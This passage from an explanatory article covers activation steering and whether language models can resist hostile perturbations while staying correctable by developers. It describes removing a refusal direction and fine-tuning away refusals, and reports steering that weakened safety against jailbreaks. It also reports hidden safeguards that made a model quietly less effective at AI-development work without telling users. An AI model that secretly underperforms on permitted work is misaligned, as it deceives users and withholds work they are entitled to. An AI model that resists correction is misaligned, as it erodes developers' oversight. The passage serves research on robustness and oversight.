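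The separate channel gave no such advantage against changes to the activations. Castillo and colleagues subtracted a direction for the concept from the residual stream while keeping fluency at no less than 80% of its original level. They could remove 39% of Mancelle-3B's concept score, compared with 10% to 65% for the other steering methods and models. Mancelle-3B therefore protects the operator's control from people who write the input, but not from people who can edit the activations.

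Developers could still reduce the conflict between resistance and correction by training the model to obey a channel like this while withstanding other changes to the residual stream. The training would have to include active control signals, because the channel also works by changing the residual stream and the model might otherwise learn to cancel its effects. Castillo and colleagues did not try recovery training.

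They also tested topics and kinds of wording, such as electrical circuits and proper names, rather than honesty or other values. The approach requires pretraining a model from scratch, and they estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass could take about half as much computation as the pretraining. Mancelle-3B also scored slightly lower on general benchmarks than the comparable Pythia model.

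### Which perturbations count as legitimate

These experiments show that training can preserve useful steering in particular cases, but not that a model can resist hostile perturbations in general while accepting legitimate ones. No model could tell a hostile perturbation from an identical legitimate one. If a safety tester and an attacker each remove the refusal direction while the model reads the same prompt, the model ends up in the same state and makes the same predictions.

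Selectivity therefore has to depend on something other than the person's purpose, such as the direction of the push or the kind of prompt. A developer could train a model to resist pushes away from refusal but not pushes towards honesty. But to be both robust and correctable, the model would have to resist harmful directions absent from the training data without also resisting useful ones. One could test this by measuring how strong a push has to be to change the model's behaviour before and after recovery training. If the resistance is selective, the required strength should rise for new attack vectors but stay the same for honesty steering, CounterSteer and the suppression of test awareness.

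Developers would still have other ways to correct a resistant model. They could keep the recovery training in a removable LoRA add-on and switch it off for tests, but then the model they test would differ from the one they deploy. They could also fine-tune the weights. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove refusals from a model trained on safety recovery examples, so resistance to one kind of disturbance does not necessarily block further training. But fine-tuning is slower than adding a vector and can change behaviour for every user.

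A developer with good intentions can still make a model less safe by steering it. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering meant to make a model more useful can also make it easier to jailbreak. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that steering meant to reduce over-refusal often weakened safety, particularly when the requests contained jailbreaks. A model that never resisted its developer's steering would be exposed to these side effects.

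The developer chooses the perturbations and targets used in training, so by default it decides what the model should resist. Users may disagree. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Fable 5 that hidden safeguards made the model less effective at helping develop advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes examples of the affected work, including building pretraining systems and designing specialised chips. According to Gizmodo, the card listed steering vectors among the possible methods and stated that users would not see the intervention.

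Anthropic expected the hidden safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended them as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms of use. Critics objected that a tool should either do what users ask or tell them it won't (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible. A rule that treated every intervention by the developer as legitimate would have allowed the hidden safeguards.
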